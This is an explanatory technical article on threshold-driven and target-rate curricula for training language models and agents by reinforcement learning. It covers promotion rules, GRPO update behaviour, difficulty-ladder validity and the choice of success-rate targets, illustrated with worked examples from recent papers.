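# Training and evaluation loops that set harder tasks when a model's scores pass a threshold

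## What is a threshold-driven curriculum?

A threshold-driven curriculum trains a model on harder tasks once its scores reach a set level. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Some evaluations of finished models work similarly, using the results of one round of tests to determine which tests come next.

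In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sorting and several hundred other kinds of computer-generated problem. For sorting, a program generates random numbers, and the model must write them out in ascending order without running any code. A second program sorts the same numbers and checks the model's answer against the result. Training starts with the shortest lists, and the lists get longer whenever the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the hardest level it has reached.

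The parts of this loop have standard names. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns a task into an answer (or, for a robot, into movements). A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a list. The checking program is the *verifier*. The number it gives to a rollout is the *reward*, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A task generator and its verifier together make an *environment*, which often has an adjustable difficulty level. In this example, the level controls the length of the list.

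The *batch score* is the average reward over a group of rollouts from the same round. If 58 of 64 answers are correct, the batch score is about 0.91. The *success rate* is the probability that the current policy solves a task, which trainers can't observe directly and must estimate from several rollouts. Batch scores vary by chance, so a policy with an 85% success rate at sorting lists will sometimes get a batch score above 90%. The *promotion threshold* is the minimum batch score at which the loop moves to harder tasks.

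Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that anyone who can solve the problems at one level can also solve those at every lower level. For example, a model that can sort any eleven numbers can sort any ten, because putting a very small number in front of the ten gives a list of eleven with essentially the same solution. Without some such relation between levels, passing level five would be weak evidence that a model is ready for level six.

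### The four steps

Every loop of this kind repeats four steps:

1. Produce a batch of tasks, by drawing them from a collection or by generating them.
2. Have the policy attempt them, usually several times each.
3. Score the rollouts and combine the scores.
4. Use the result to decide what the next batch should contain.

In training, the scored rollouts also update the policy. An evaluation runs the same loop without the update, so the tasks change while the model stays the same.

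Systems differ in what controls each step. In *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2026), Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash writes a course for a separate blackjack-playing agent. Each stage of the course has a goal, a set of permitted moves and a success threshold, such as a target win rate. The agent trains until it reaches the threshold or the stage's episode limit, which is at most 100,000. Gemini then receives a short summary of the win rate and common errors and decides whether the agent advances or trains more, so reaching the threshold does not automatically promote the agent.

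### How the policy learns from a batch

When the policy is a language model, the usual way to train it on scores is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from DeepSeek, introduced the method, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes GRPO and its variants as the default. The policy produces a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier or another scorer rates each one. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the policy tries to sort one list eight times and succeeds twice, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of above-average answers more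 likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the policy may move. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average instead. However, GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so the policy learns nothing from a list that it always sorts correctly or never does.

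### Four ways to order tasks

The oldest option is a schedule fixed in advance. The designer decides how long each stage will last, or how the mixture of easy and hard tasks will shift, and the model's scores don't affect the schedule. One schedule in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) begins with mostly trivial and easy problems and gradually shifts to harder ones along a cosine curve. Fixed schedules are simple to run and reproduce, but the designer has to guess how long the model will need.

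*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) switches to a threshold because a preset lesson may be too short, or so long that it over-trains the model. Its learning agent works in simulated arenas with obstacles. Each new lesson adds two tiles, up to 20, and lasts until a chosen measure of performance exceeds a baseline. The researchers compared several measures, including the training loss and the number of steps taken, and the average final reward produced the best model. This result comes from one group and one task, but it favours tracking the batch score.

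A *target-rate rule* raises or lowers the difficulty to keep the success rate near a chosen value. A simple promotion threshold only raises the difficulty, and does so when the score passes a set level. The easy-to-hard study used a target-rate method, Self-Evolve, for comparison, and describes it as sampling problems that the model solves about 50% of the time.

The fourth option is a teacher that learns which tasks help. *Towards AGI A Pragmatic Approach Towards Self Evolving Agent* (2026) sorts tasks into buckets and treats the choice of bucket as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The reward here is the expected improvement in the agent's performance divided by the cost of training on that bucket. The agent soon learns what it can from a bucket, so the rewards keep changing and the teacher has to keep re-estimating them.

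These categories overlap in practice. The bandit teacher combines two of the four, because it trains a copy of the agent on its chosen bucket until the copy meets a performance threshold. The bandit formulation also comes from Self-Evolve, which the easy-to-hard study describes as sampling at a 50% solve rate. The two descriptions are compatible if the bandit's reward is largest for problems the policy solves about half the time.

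In *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) survey 107 strategies from 90 papers on language processing and separate the *difficulty function*, which rates the tasks, from the *scheduler*, which decides when the model sees them. The word "difficulty" causes some confusion because a rating can be fixed, like the length of a list, or depend on the model's current state, like its success rate. If the lists are longer than last week's, the scheduler made the tasks harder, but a change in success rate may come from either the tasks or the model. Toborek and colleagues conclude that much of the literature is hard to compare because papers on "curriculum learning" often combine quite different ratings and schedulers.

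### Choosing tasks and generating them

All four kinds of rule need a supply of tasks. Many systems choose from an existing pool. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trains an agent to carry out research, has the policy attempt every question eight times before each stage of training and keeps the questions with between one and seven correct attempts. Questions with eight are too easy to be useful, and those with none are either impossible or too noisy. This kind of filter works with any collection of questions that has a scorer, even if nobody can rate their difficulty beforehand. But it can't add harder questions, so it stops helping once the policy can reliably answer even the hardest questions in the pool.

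A generator can keep producing longer lists for as long as training continues. It can even produce tasks that the environment itself can't solve. For example, a program can make a Sudoku puzzle by filling in a complete valid grid and hiding some of the cells, then check an answer by applying the rules of the game, without ever having to solve a puzzle. But someone has to write a generator and a verifier for each kind of task, and Zeng and colleagues built their 400 environments by hand. A language model can also write the tasks, though it may produce faulty problems or checks.

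### Where the idea comes from

The machine-learning side of the history usually starts with the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language (*Learning and development in neural networks*, 1993). The sentences could contain nested relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", so the network had to keep track of which noun went with which verb. It failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman then divided the training into five phases, each lasting five passes through the data. The first phase used 10,000 simple sentences, the next three replaced them with complex ones a quarter at a time, and the last used only complex sentences. This time the network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences.

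In a second experiment, Elman left the sentences unchanged and limited the network's memory instead, at first wiping it after every third or fourth word. Five passes were not enough for the first phase, which needed twelve to reach performance comparable to the earlier experiment. In effect, Elman was manually adjusting the length of the phase based on the network's results.

It is less clear how far the result generalizes. Elman pointed out that networks learn some other problems best when all the data is available at once, and get stuck if they see only part of it. *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, a reply to Elman's work, reports evidence that recurrent networks do not need simplified input to learn language-like grammars.

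*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the approach its name and tested it on larger problems. In one experiment, a network learning to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart did best when it spent the first half of its training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone could not explain the gain. In another, a language model started with text containing only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 words with each pass through Wikipedia. The final improvement was small but statistically significant.

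Their formal definition is stricter than current usage. It requires the variety of examples to increase as the curriculum proceeds, and it allows the weight on any given example to grow but never shrink. This excludes Elman's schedule, which ends with no simple sentences, and any threshold loop that drops the easy tasks after a promotion.

Apart from Elman's informal adjustment, none of these experiments used a score to decide when to move on. The closest precedent for doing so is in schools. In mastery learning, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom set out in 1971, teachers divide a course into units of a week or two. According to ASCD's *Lessons of Mastery Learning*, students take a test at the end of each unit, do corrective work on the gaps it reveals, and then take a second, parallel test on the same goals. Some versions repeat the cycle until nearly everyone reaches the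 required score, while others move the class on after one retest regardless of the results. This closely resembles a promotion threshold, but Bengio and colleagues credited Elman and the practice of "shaping" in animal training, not mastery learning.

### Why the subject returned

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the pace in their experiments was "fixed arbitrarily". They suggested that a learner could instead concentrate on examples near the limit of its abilities, and left that for future work. Pacing became a pressing problem when developers began to train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code. As the model improves, more and more of a fixed dataset quickly becomes too easy to learn from, while the hardest problems may stay out of reach for the whole run.

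One of the starting models in *RLVE* was ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that its developers had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until its performance levelled off. A further 3,600 GPU-hours on the same dataset raised its average score across six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Collecting new problems is expensive. According to Zeng and colleagues, building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours. A larger dataset would also tend to become too easy, because it is still fixed.

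GRPO also greatly reduced the compute needed to pace training by results. The method already requires several scored attempts at every task (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question), so the trainer can estimate the current success rate from those scores and use it to set the difficulty of the next batch with almost no extra compute.

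## How does a batch score decide the next tasks?

Systems use several different rules to turn the scores from one batch into a difficulty setting for the next.

### Raising the top level

In the sorting example, Zeng and colleagues keep track of four numbers. Two of them, ℓ and h, are the lowest and highest difficulty levels in use, and both start at 0. The other two are counters for level h only: b is the number of attempts at that level, and a is the number of correct ones. Training repeats these steps:

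1. Choose a level between ℓ and h at random, with equal probability, and generate a problem at that level.
2. Have the policy attempt the problem several times. If it came from level h, add the attempts to b and the correct ones to a.
3. Once b reaches a minimum count, calculate a/b. If the result is at least 0.9, raise h by one.
4. Set a and b back to zero, whether or not h went up.
5. If more than four levels are now in use, raise ℓ until there are four.

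The minimum number of rollouts is eight times the number of attempts per problem, so every promotion depends on at least eight problems. With eight attempts per problem, the minimum is 64 rollouts.

Suppose levels 0 to 3 are in use and the policy gets 59 of 64 attempts right at level 3. Since 59/64 is about 0.92, the top level rises to 4. That would leave five levels in use, one too many, so ℓ becomes 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 and the loop stops generating level-0 problems. If the policy had got 57 right (0.89), the top level would have stayed at 3 and both counters would have restarted from zero. Zeng and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem, so the minimum count rises to 128 attempts, of which 116 must be correct.

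The reset keeps old failures from holding back a policy that has since improved, but it also discards evidence and gives a policy just below the threshold a new chance to pass by luck at every check. The four-level window keeps enough of the training at the highest level the policy has reached. Without it, a policy at level 12 would get only one problem in 13 from that level, instead of one in four.

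The counters used to promote the policy record only whether each answer is correct, but the training reward for sorting also gives partial credit. This reward is the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power, so an answer with eight of ten numbers in place gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A list of the wrong length gets −0.5, and an unreadable answer gets −1.

When training covers many environments, the loop picks one at random for each new problem, and each environment has its own ℓ, h, a and b. This makes promotions fairly slow. With 256 environments and 384 problems per training step, an environment gets an average of 1.5 problems per step, and only a quarter of those come from its top level once the window is full. Collecting eight top-level problems therefore takes about 20 steps. Zeng and colleagues recorded top levels ranging from 0 to 12 after 400 steps.

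### Other ways to use a threshold

The threshold can vary by level. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) trains agents to navigate simulated 3D worlds at eight difficulty levels. Its threshold is 0.80 at the lowest level and falls by 0.05 per level, to 0.45 at the highest. The agent's average success rate over the last five epochs, or rounds of training, must exceed the threshold. This is a rolling average, whereas Zeng and colleagues use a reset. Lower thresholds make an agent less likely to get stuck on a level where even a good agent often fails, but they also mean it can leave the upper levels while still failing nearly half the time.

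A promotion also doesn't have to remove the easy tasks. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SWEAR*, trained a model to answer questions about audio recordings. They sorted the questions by difficulty into four buckets of equal size and started with the easiest. A competence score c, between 0 and 1, then controls when the next bucket opens:

new c = c + (average quality − 0.5) × (1 − c)

The average quality comes from recent answers in the hardest open bucket. The last factor has a minimum value so that the score keeps changing when c is close to 1. The second bucket opens when c reaches 0.25, the third at 0.5 and the fourth at 0.75.

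For example, if the average quality is 0.7, c goes from 0 to 0.2 after one update and to 0.36 after the next, which opens the second bucket. The loop then sets c back to 0.25, so a very good result cannot advance the model by two buckets at once. The earlier buckets stay open, but the loop samples from them less and less, whereas Zeng and colleagues' window removes old levels completely.

### Steering towards a target success rate

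Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, trained language models on reasoning problems that they had converted from programming contests. A typical problem gives the model a list of numbers or a network and asks for a result that a program could calculate. The difficulty level controls the size of the list or network, and the loop adjusts it after every step:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target)

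The updated difficulty must stay between 0 and the environment's highest level. It changes more when accuracy is further from the target, and the number β controls how fast it changes.

Suppose the difficulty is 2.0, β is 2, the target is 0.5 and the policy gets 65% of its attempts right. The new difficulty is 2.0 + 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 2.3. The environment can only generate problems at whole-number levels, so a batch of ten has three problems at level 3 and seven at level 2, which average 2.3. If accuracy on that batch is 40%, the difficulty falls to 2.1, and the next batch has one problem at level 3 and nine at level 2.

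These values of β and the target are illustrative, because Xu and colleagues' table of training settings lists neither. In their experiments, each environment supplied one problem per step, and the policy attempted it eight times. A single problem can't mix two levels, so a difficulty of 2.3 rounds to level 2. The accuracy also depends heavily on how hard that problem happened to be. But the loop keeps the fraction from step to step, so small increases eventually add up to a new level.

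A policy that gets 70% right at level 5 will usually stay there under a 90% threshold unless it improves. Under this rule, with its 50% target, the difficulty keeps rising until the policy gets only about half of its attempts right.

### Retiring an environment

Xu and colleagues had 2,739 environments but trained on only 64 at a time. They reasoned that a policy learns little if it visits each environment briefly and moves on before making progress. After every step, the loop retires an environment from the active set if any of these conditions holds:

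- Its difficulty has stopped rising. The loop fits a straight line to the difficulty over the last ten steps and retires the environment if the slope is zero or negative.
- The policy has got every attempt wrong for five steps in a row.
- The environment has been at its highest level for five steps in a row.

A random environment from the pool then takes its place. The retired one goes back into the pool, because the policy may make progress on it later, after learning from other environments.

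The slope test measures progress, not whether the problems suit the policy. Suppose the policy solves half of an environment's problems and has stopped improving. The difficulty will fluctuate around a constant value, and chance alone will make the ten-step slope negative about half the time. The loop will soon retire the environment, even though the policy's success rate is exactly what the difficulty rule aims for.

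Xu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the system is not very sensitive to these settings. Changing the ten-step window to five or 20 steps lowered the average benchmark score by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Changing the two five-step limits to one step or ten lowered it by 1.3 and 2.1 points. Three runs with the standard settings differed by less than 0.8 points, so the five-step limits probably matter. The researchers attribute these larger drops to short limits discarding environments during a temporary slump and long limits wasting compute on environments where the policy is learning nothing.

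### Leaving the difficulty alone between two marks

A target-rate rule changes the difficulty after almost every batch, because accuracy is rarely exactly on target. In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used two thresholds with a gap between them when training language models to use software tools, such as a weather search, on behalf of a user. A fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the tasks, simulated the user and the tools' replies, and graded each finished conversation. The grade was 1 if the conversation met all the criteria, 0 if it met most of them, and −1 if it met few or contained severe errors.

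The difficulty is a number from about 1 to 100. It changes after each batch according to the average grade:

- above 0.5, the difficulty rises by 3;
- below 0, it falls by 3;
- from 0 to 0.5, it stays the same.

If 60 of 100 conversations get a 1, 30 get a 0 and 10 get a −1, the average is exactly 0.5 and the difficulty does not change. With one more 1 and one fewer −1, the average is 0.52 and the difficulty goes up. Every step is the same size, so an average of 0.95 raises the difficulty by the same amount as 0.52. Raising the difficulty from 1 to 100 takes 33 increases.

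These averages are not success rates, because the middle grade lets batches with different success rates have the same average. For example, a batch in which every conversation gets a 0 has no full successes, but its average is the same as that of a batch in which half get a 1 and half get a −1, so the rule treats them identically.

The single difficulty number controls many features of the task. As it rises, the agent has more tools, up to ten, and needs longer conversations to finish. Its instructions shrink from a few paragraphs to "You are a helpful assistant." The simulated user also becomes less knowledgeable and less clear. Some features change at only a few difficulty levels. For example, the user is an expert up to difficulty 49, a beginner from 50 to 99, and a novice only at 100.

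The grader also applies more criteria as the difficulty rises. The full list covers whether the agent met the user's aim, used the expected tools correctly, invented nothing, avoided redundant attempts and worked efficiently. The same conversation could therefore receive a 1 early in training and a 0 later. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because the average can fall even when neither the policy nor the tasks have changed.

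Tying every task feature to one number also makes the tasks in a batch too similar. For example, detailed instructions would always come with an expert user. Tang and colleagues therefore gave each task a 50% chance of having some features chosen at random, up to the limit set by the current difficulty. These features are the number of tools, the number of expected tool calls, the length of the conversation, the user's expertise and the clarity of the request. Without this randomness, scores on a tool-use benchmark fell by one to two points.

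The difficulty reached its upper limit about halfway through training. After that, the rule could only hold the difficulty steady or lower it.

### Moving through a fixed pool of problems

The rules so far mostly depend on a generator that can produce a problem at any level. For competition mathematics, trainers usually have a fixed collection of problems instead. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdaRFT, which moves a target difficulty through such a collection.

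First, a separate model, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, attempts each problem 128 times. The problem's difficulty rating is the percentage of attempts that fail, so a problem the model solves 96 times has a rating of 25. The researchers chose this model because a much stronger one would solve nearly every problem and a much weaker one almost none, so neither would separate the easy problems from the hard ones.

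Training starts with a target difficulty T of 0. At each step, the loop selects the 1,024 problems with ratings closest to T, trains the policy on them and updates the target:

new T = T + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5))

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. T must stay within the range of ratings in the pool. The tanh function is almost linear near zero but flattens out for larger values, which limits large jumps in T. If T is 40 and the policy gets 65% of its answers right, T rises by about 14.6, to 54.6. If every answer is correct, T rises by about 38, instead of the 50 that a linear update would add.

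These are still large steps. In a pool of 10,000 problems spread evenly across the ratings, the nearest 1,024 cover about five points on either side of the target, so the move from 40 to 54.6 skips problems rated between about 45 and 50. If the average reward is exactly 0.5, however, T does not move, and the next batch contains the same 1,024 problems. Shi and colleagues suggest sampling at random from around the target to add variety, but did not test this.

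The update needs almost no computation, but rating 10,000 problems takes 1.28 million attempts before training begins. A trainer can reuse the ratings for other models and experiments, and can save compute by making fewer attempts. With 64 attempts per problem instead of 128, the estimated success rate was within five percentage points of the 128-attempt estimate more than 90% of the time, and with 40 attempts about 80% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each problem from 1 to 5. Training with these ratings worked less well than training with the measured ones, but better than training without a curriculum.

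### How the rules differ

| Rule | Can the difficulty fall? | Does each environment have its own level? | What does the trainer have to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threshold with a four-level window | No | Yes | Correct and total attempts at the top level |
| Target success rate | Yes, whenever accuracy is below the target | Yes | Accuracy in each environment at every step |
| Two thresholds | Yes, when the average grade is below 0 | No, all tasks share one level | Average grade of the whole batch |
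| Moving target in a rated pool | Yes, whenever the average reward is below 0.5 | No, the whole pool shares one target | Average reward, plus a rating for every problem before training |

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) also draws the contrast in the second column. It describes Zeng and colleagues' rule as mainly moving difficulty forward, while Xu and colleagues adjust difficulty to stay near a target. If the difficulty can only rise, a lucky batch leaves the policy with a top level it isn't ready for. The damage is limited because three quarters of the problems still come from the three levels below. However, if the policy later forgets how to solve problems from a level that has left the window, the loop won't detect this or bring the level back. A rule that can lower the difficulty corrects both mistakes, as long as the forgetting shows up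 in the current scores. But it also reacts to bad luck, such as a single unusually hard problem.

Separate levels matter most when the environments have nothing in common. Level 5 in sorting isn't comparable to level 5 in multiplication, so a shared level would be too easy in some environments and too hard in others. Shi and colleagues can use a single target because they rate every problem by the failure rate of one model. But the policy may have different strengths from that model. If it is better at algebra and worse at geometry, a target of 50 will give it algebra problems that are too easy and geometry problems that are too hard. The average reward could still be exactly 0.5, in which case the rule would leave the target at 50.

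The rules also differ in how much of the data they use. Once the window is full, Zeng and colleagues' counters exclude about three quarters of the rollouts, which come from levels below the top. The other three rules use every score in the batch, so they can react faster, but an average over a mixture of tasks is harder to interpret than a success rate at a single level.

### What makes a difficulty ladder valid?

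All of these rules assume that a higher level number means a harder task. Suppose level 4 is harder than level 5. A policy that can solve levels 3 and 5 but not level 4 may never reach level 5. A threshold rule will keep it at level 4, while a target-rate rule will move it back and forth between level 3, where it succeeds, and level 4, where it fails.

Zeng and colleagues try to prevent this with the requirement already described for sorting, that the ability to solve one level implies the ability to solve the levels below it. Integration also meets this requirement, because anyone who can integrate the longer expression f + 1 can also integrate f. In another of their environments, the task is to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once, where some links only go one way. A small network can be made larger by adding a point with links to all the others and none coming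 back. Any valid route must then start at the new point, and the rest of the route solves the original problem.

This argument applies only to a solver that can handle every problem at a level. A policy with a 90% success rate can't, and the 10% it gets wrong could include the problems that correspond to easier ones. So the requirement puts the levels in a logical order but does not guarantee that the policy's success rate falls at each step. A trainer can check whether it does by testing one policy on all the levels.

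The requirement also doesn't specify how far apart the levels should be. In the sorting environment, each level makes the list about 10% longer. For a list of five numbers, that is only half a number, so some early promotions may not change the length. In the Sudoku environment, the level sets the maximum grid size, so a high level can still produce a small puzzle.

Xu and colleagues build their difficulty ladders automatically. A language model reads each contest problem and identifies the quantities that control its size, such as the length of a list. A search then finds the largest size that fits within the policy's prompt limit and the checking program's time limit. Sizes increase from level to level by equal amounts if the range is small and by equal ratios if it is large. In one environment, the lists contain 11 numbers at level 9, 14 at level 10 and 318 at level 22. Levels 2 and 3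 both give lists of two numbers, so moving between them does not change the difficulty.

A larger input often makes a problem harder, but not always in the intended way. In the environment with 318 numbers, the policy must choose which signs to reverse at the start and end of the list to get the largest total. However, the generator that Xu and colleagues print for this problem draws only positive numbers, so the best choice is always to reverse nothing and add up the list. Higher levels are probably still harder because there is more to add, but they test only long addition. A policy could pass every level without learning to solve the original problem.

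Difficulty can also depend on several settings at once. The navigation tasks in *SimWorld Studio* vary the length of the route, the angle the agent must turn at the start and the number of moving obstacles. At the lowest level, the route is 4 to 8 metres long, the turn is at most 15 degrees and there are no obstacles. At the next level, the route is 6 to 10 metres long, the turn is up to 30 degrees and obstacles cover 5% of the floor. Raising all three together avoids having to decide whether a long, empty route is harder than a short, crowded one, but the agent never trains on many combinations, such as a long route without obstacles.

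Another approach is to measure the difficulty of each task instead of building it into the design. Shi and colleagues use ratings of this kind, which agree only loosely with human judgement. The rating model solved 86% of the problems in the easiest of five human-labelled categories and 53% in the hardest, but the correlation across individual problems was only −0.34. In *CoDiQ* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a question to make it harder, and each new version is scored for difficulty. The rewriting stops when a version scores as easier than an earlier one or a second model judges it unsolvable. Measuring difficulty works for problems with no obvious size setting, but the accuracy of the task order depends on the model that provides the scores.

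*Frontier Learning* (2026) points out that Xu and colleagues' method needs levels in a known order, whereas a generator may have many settings that affect difficulty in unpredictable ways. Its method instead searches directly through combinations of settings, favouring those with high "regret", which is roughly the gap between the policy's current score and the best achievable one. The settings don't have to be ranked in advance, but the loop has to estimate the regret for each combination it tries, while a method with ordered levels needs only the current level and a recent score.

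## What success rate should the rule use, and how many attempts does it need?

Zeng and colleagues wait for a 90% success rate before raising the difficulty, while Shi and colleagues adjust the difficulty to keep the rate near 50%. Both rates can be reasonable because they serve different purposes. Either rule can go wrong if it uses too few attempts to distinguish a real change in the success rate from luck.

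### Why very easy and very hard tasks teach nothing

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same problem. If all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, each reward minus the group average is 0 (1 − 1 or 0 − 0).

The success rate p determines how much the rewards vary. A pass-or-fail reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared reward is also p. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

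variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a single pass/fail attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

A group of G attempts is useless to GRPO if all of them succeed, which has probability p^G, or if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G:

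| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group with 8 attempts | With 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% or 30% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% or 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 95% or 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 99% or 1% | 8% | 15% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how much compute this wastes on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. The language model Llama-3.1-8B had already attempted each problem 64 times. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give GRPO nothing to learn from. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%. Larger groups can't remove the waste completely, because the model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% of them never.

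DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards the uniform groups and samples more problems to replace them. Every update then uses mixed groups, but the discarded attempts still take compute. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, DAPO learned fastest per update but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Bay and Yearick also prove an exact formula for the size of the update. If k of the G attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO's update for that problem is:

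update = [√(k(G − k)) / G] × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers)

A "direction" here is the change to the policy that would make a given answer more likely. The part in square brackets is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the update would be proportional to the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The division cancels one of the two factors, so the update is proportional to the standard deviation. It still peaks at a 50% success rate, but the peak is flatter. If the directions differ by the same amount, a group with seven successes out of eight gets an update about 66% as large as a group with four. Without the division, it would be 44% as large.

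Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". When groups are large, GRPO weights each small improvement in a problem's success rate, p, by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 95%, so improving from 95% to 96% counts for more than twice as much as improving from 50% to 51%. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, which makes the weight 1 at every success rate.

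On Big-Math, if groups were very large, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. With groups of eight, the difference in the simulation was much smaller, 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it, because so many groups at the extremes are uniform. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, the simulation is weak evidence about how a language model would learn, because it represented each problem by a single adjustable number, so learning one problem couldn't affect another.

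Small groups also distort the updates on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer scores 0.95 above the true average. But a mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its average is at least 0.125, and a correct answer scores at most 0.875 above that. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this kind of underestimate affects all problems with success rates below 50%, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct it.

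The obvious fix is to make more attempts at problems with very high or very low success rates. At a 50% success rate, a group of 11 attempts gives on average 95% of the update that a very large group would give. According to Bay and Yearick, reaching the same 95% takes 36 attempts at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 69 attempts at 5% or 95%. A trainer who makes eight attempts at every problem therefore gets a smaller share of the possible update from very easy or very hard problems than from medium ones.

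### Why 90% and 50% can both be right

The target success rate determines which tasks the policy trains on now. If the aim is the largest update from each attempt, the p(1 − p) criterion gives a target of 50%, because its value is highest when the success rate p is 0.5.

A promotion threshold sets how well a policy must learn a level before moving on. It is usually well above a 50% success rate, because a policy that fails half the time may not be ready for a level that builds on the current one.

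With a high threshold, the policy still trains on tasks of medium difficulty. If it starts a new level with a 20% success rate, it has to pass through 50% on the way to 90%, and it learns throughout. Even at 90%, more than half of the groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so training is slower near the threshold but still useful. A 99% threshold would be much more wasteful, because 92% of the groups would provide no learning signal by the time the policy reached it.

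It is hard to judge whether a threshold is too strict, because a stricter one can raise scores after promotion merely by letting through a smaller and stronger group. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) gives this warning about tutoring software, which has to decide when a student should move on. The paper tests 12 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99 and measures how many students pass, how long they take, and how well they do on their next five questions after passing. The same problem could arise in a loop with hundreds of environments. If a strict threshold promotes the policy only in the environments that are easiest for it, high scores there don't show that the extra training helped.

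### How strong is the case for 50%?

The derivation shows that tasks of medium difficulty produce the largest updates, other things being equal, but not that these updates improve the most useful skills. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on the most informative tasks did not produce the best final model.

Shi and colleagues support their 50% target with a related argument that the distance between the starting policy and the best policy for a problem, by one standard measure, is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. They describe this as an intuition, not a proof. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with targets of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the 50% target gave the highest accuracy throughout training. They used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, so the advantage of medium-difficulty tasks may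 extend beyond GRPO. But they ran each setting only once, and the targets were too far apart to show whether 50% is better than 40% or 65%.

Aiming for 50% also requires knowing which tasks are at 50%. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately success rates can be estimated while a policy is learning. Even estimates from eight new attempts by the current policy were off by about 0.17 on average. The existing methods they tested, including reusing results from previous attempts at each problem, had errors above 0.25, or two attempts in eight. These errors began to grow after about 40 training steps, as the policy moved further from the one that had produced the earlier results.

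To reduce the error, Zhou and colleagues keep old attempts but give more weight to those the current policy would likely produce. They also choose problems at random, favoring those of medium difficulty, so some easy and hard problems stay in training.

In one comparison, selecting problems with an estimated success rate of 50% usually made training faster but added little to final accuracy. Training on randomly chosen problems gave 67.4% on a 500-question mathematics test, and the selection methods gave 67.9% to 69.8%. A single score on a test of that size has a standard error of about two points, so most of these differences could be chance.

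### Predicting which questions will split the attempts

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, trained a small language model, the *selector*, to find suitable questions before the policy attempts them. Their main dataset has more than three million mathematics problems, too many to build up a useful record of attempts at each one. The selector instead learns to judge new questions from their text:

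1. Draw eight questions at random.
2. Have the selector predict, for each question, the standard deviation of the rewards the policy would get.
3. Usually train on the question with the highest prediction. One time in five, pick one of the eight at random instead.
4. Have the policy attempt the question 16 times and update it with GRPO.
5. Calculate the actual standard deviation, and use the results from the latest 128 questions to retrain the selector.

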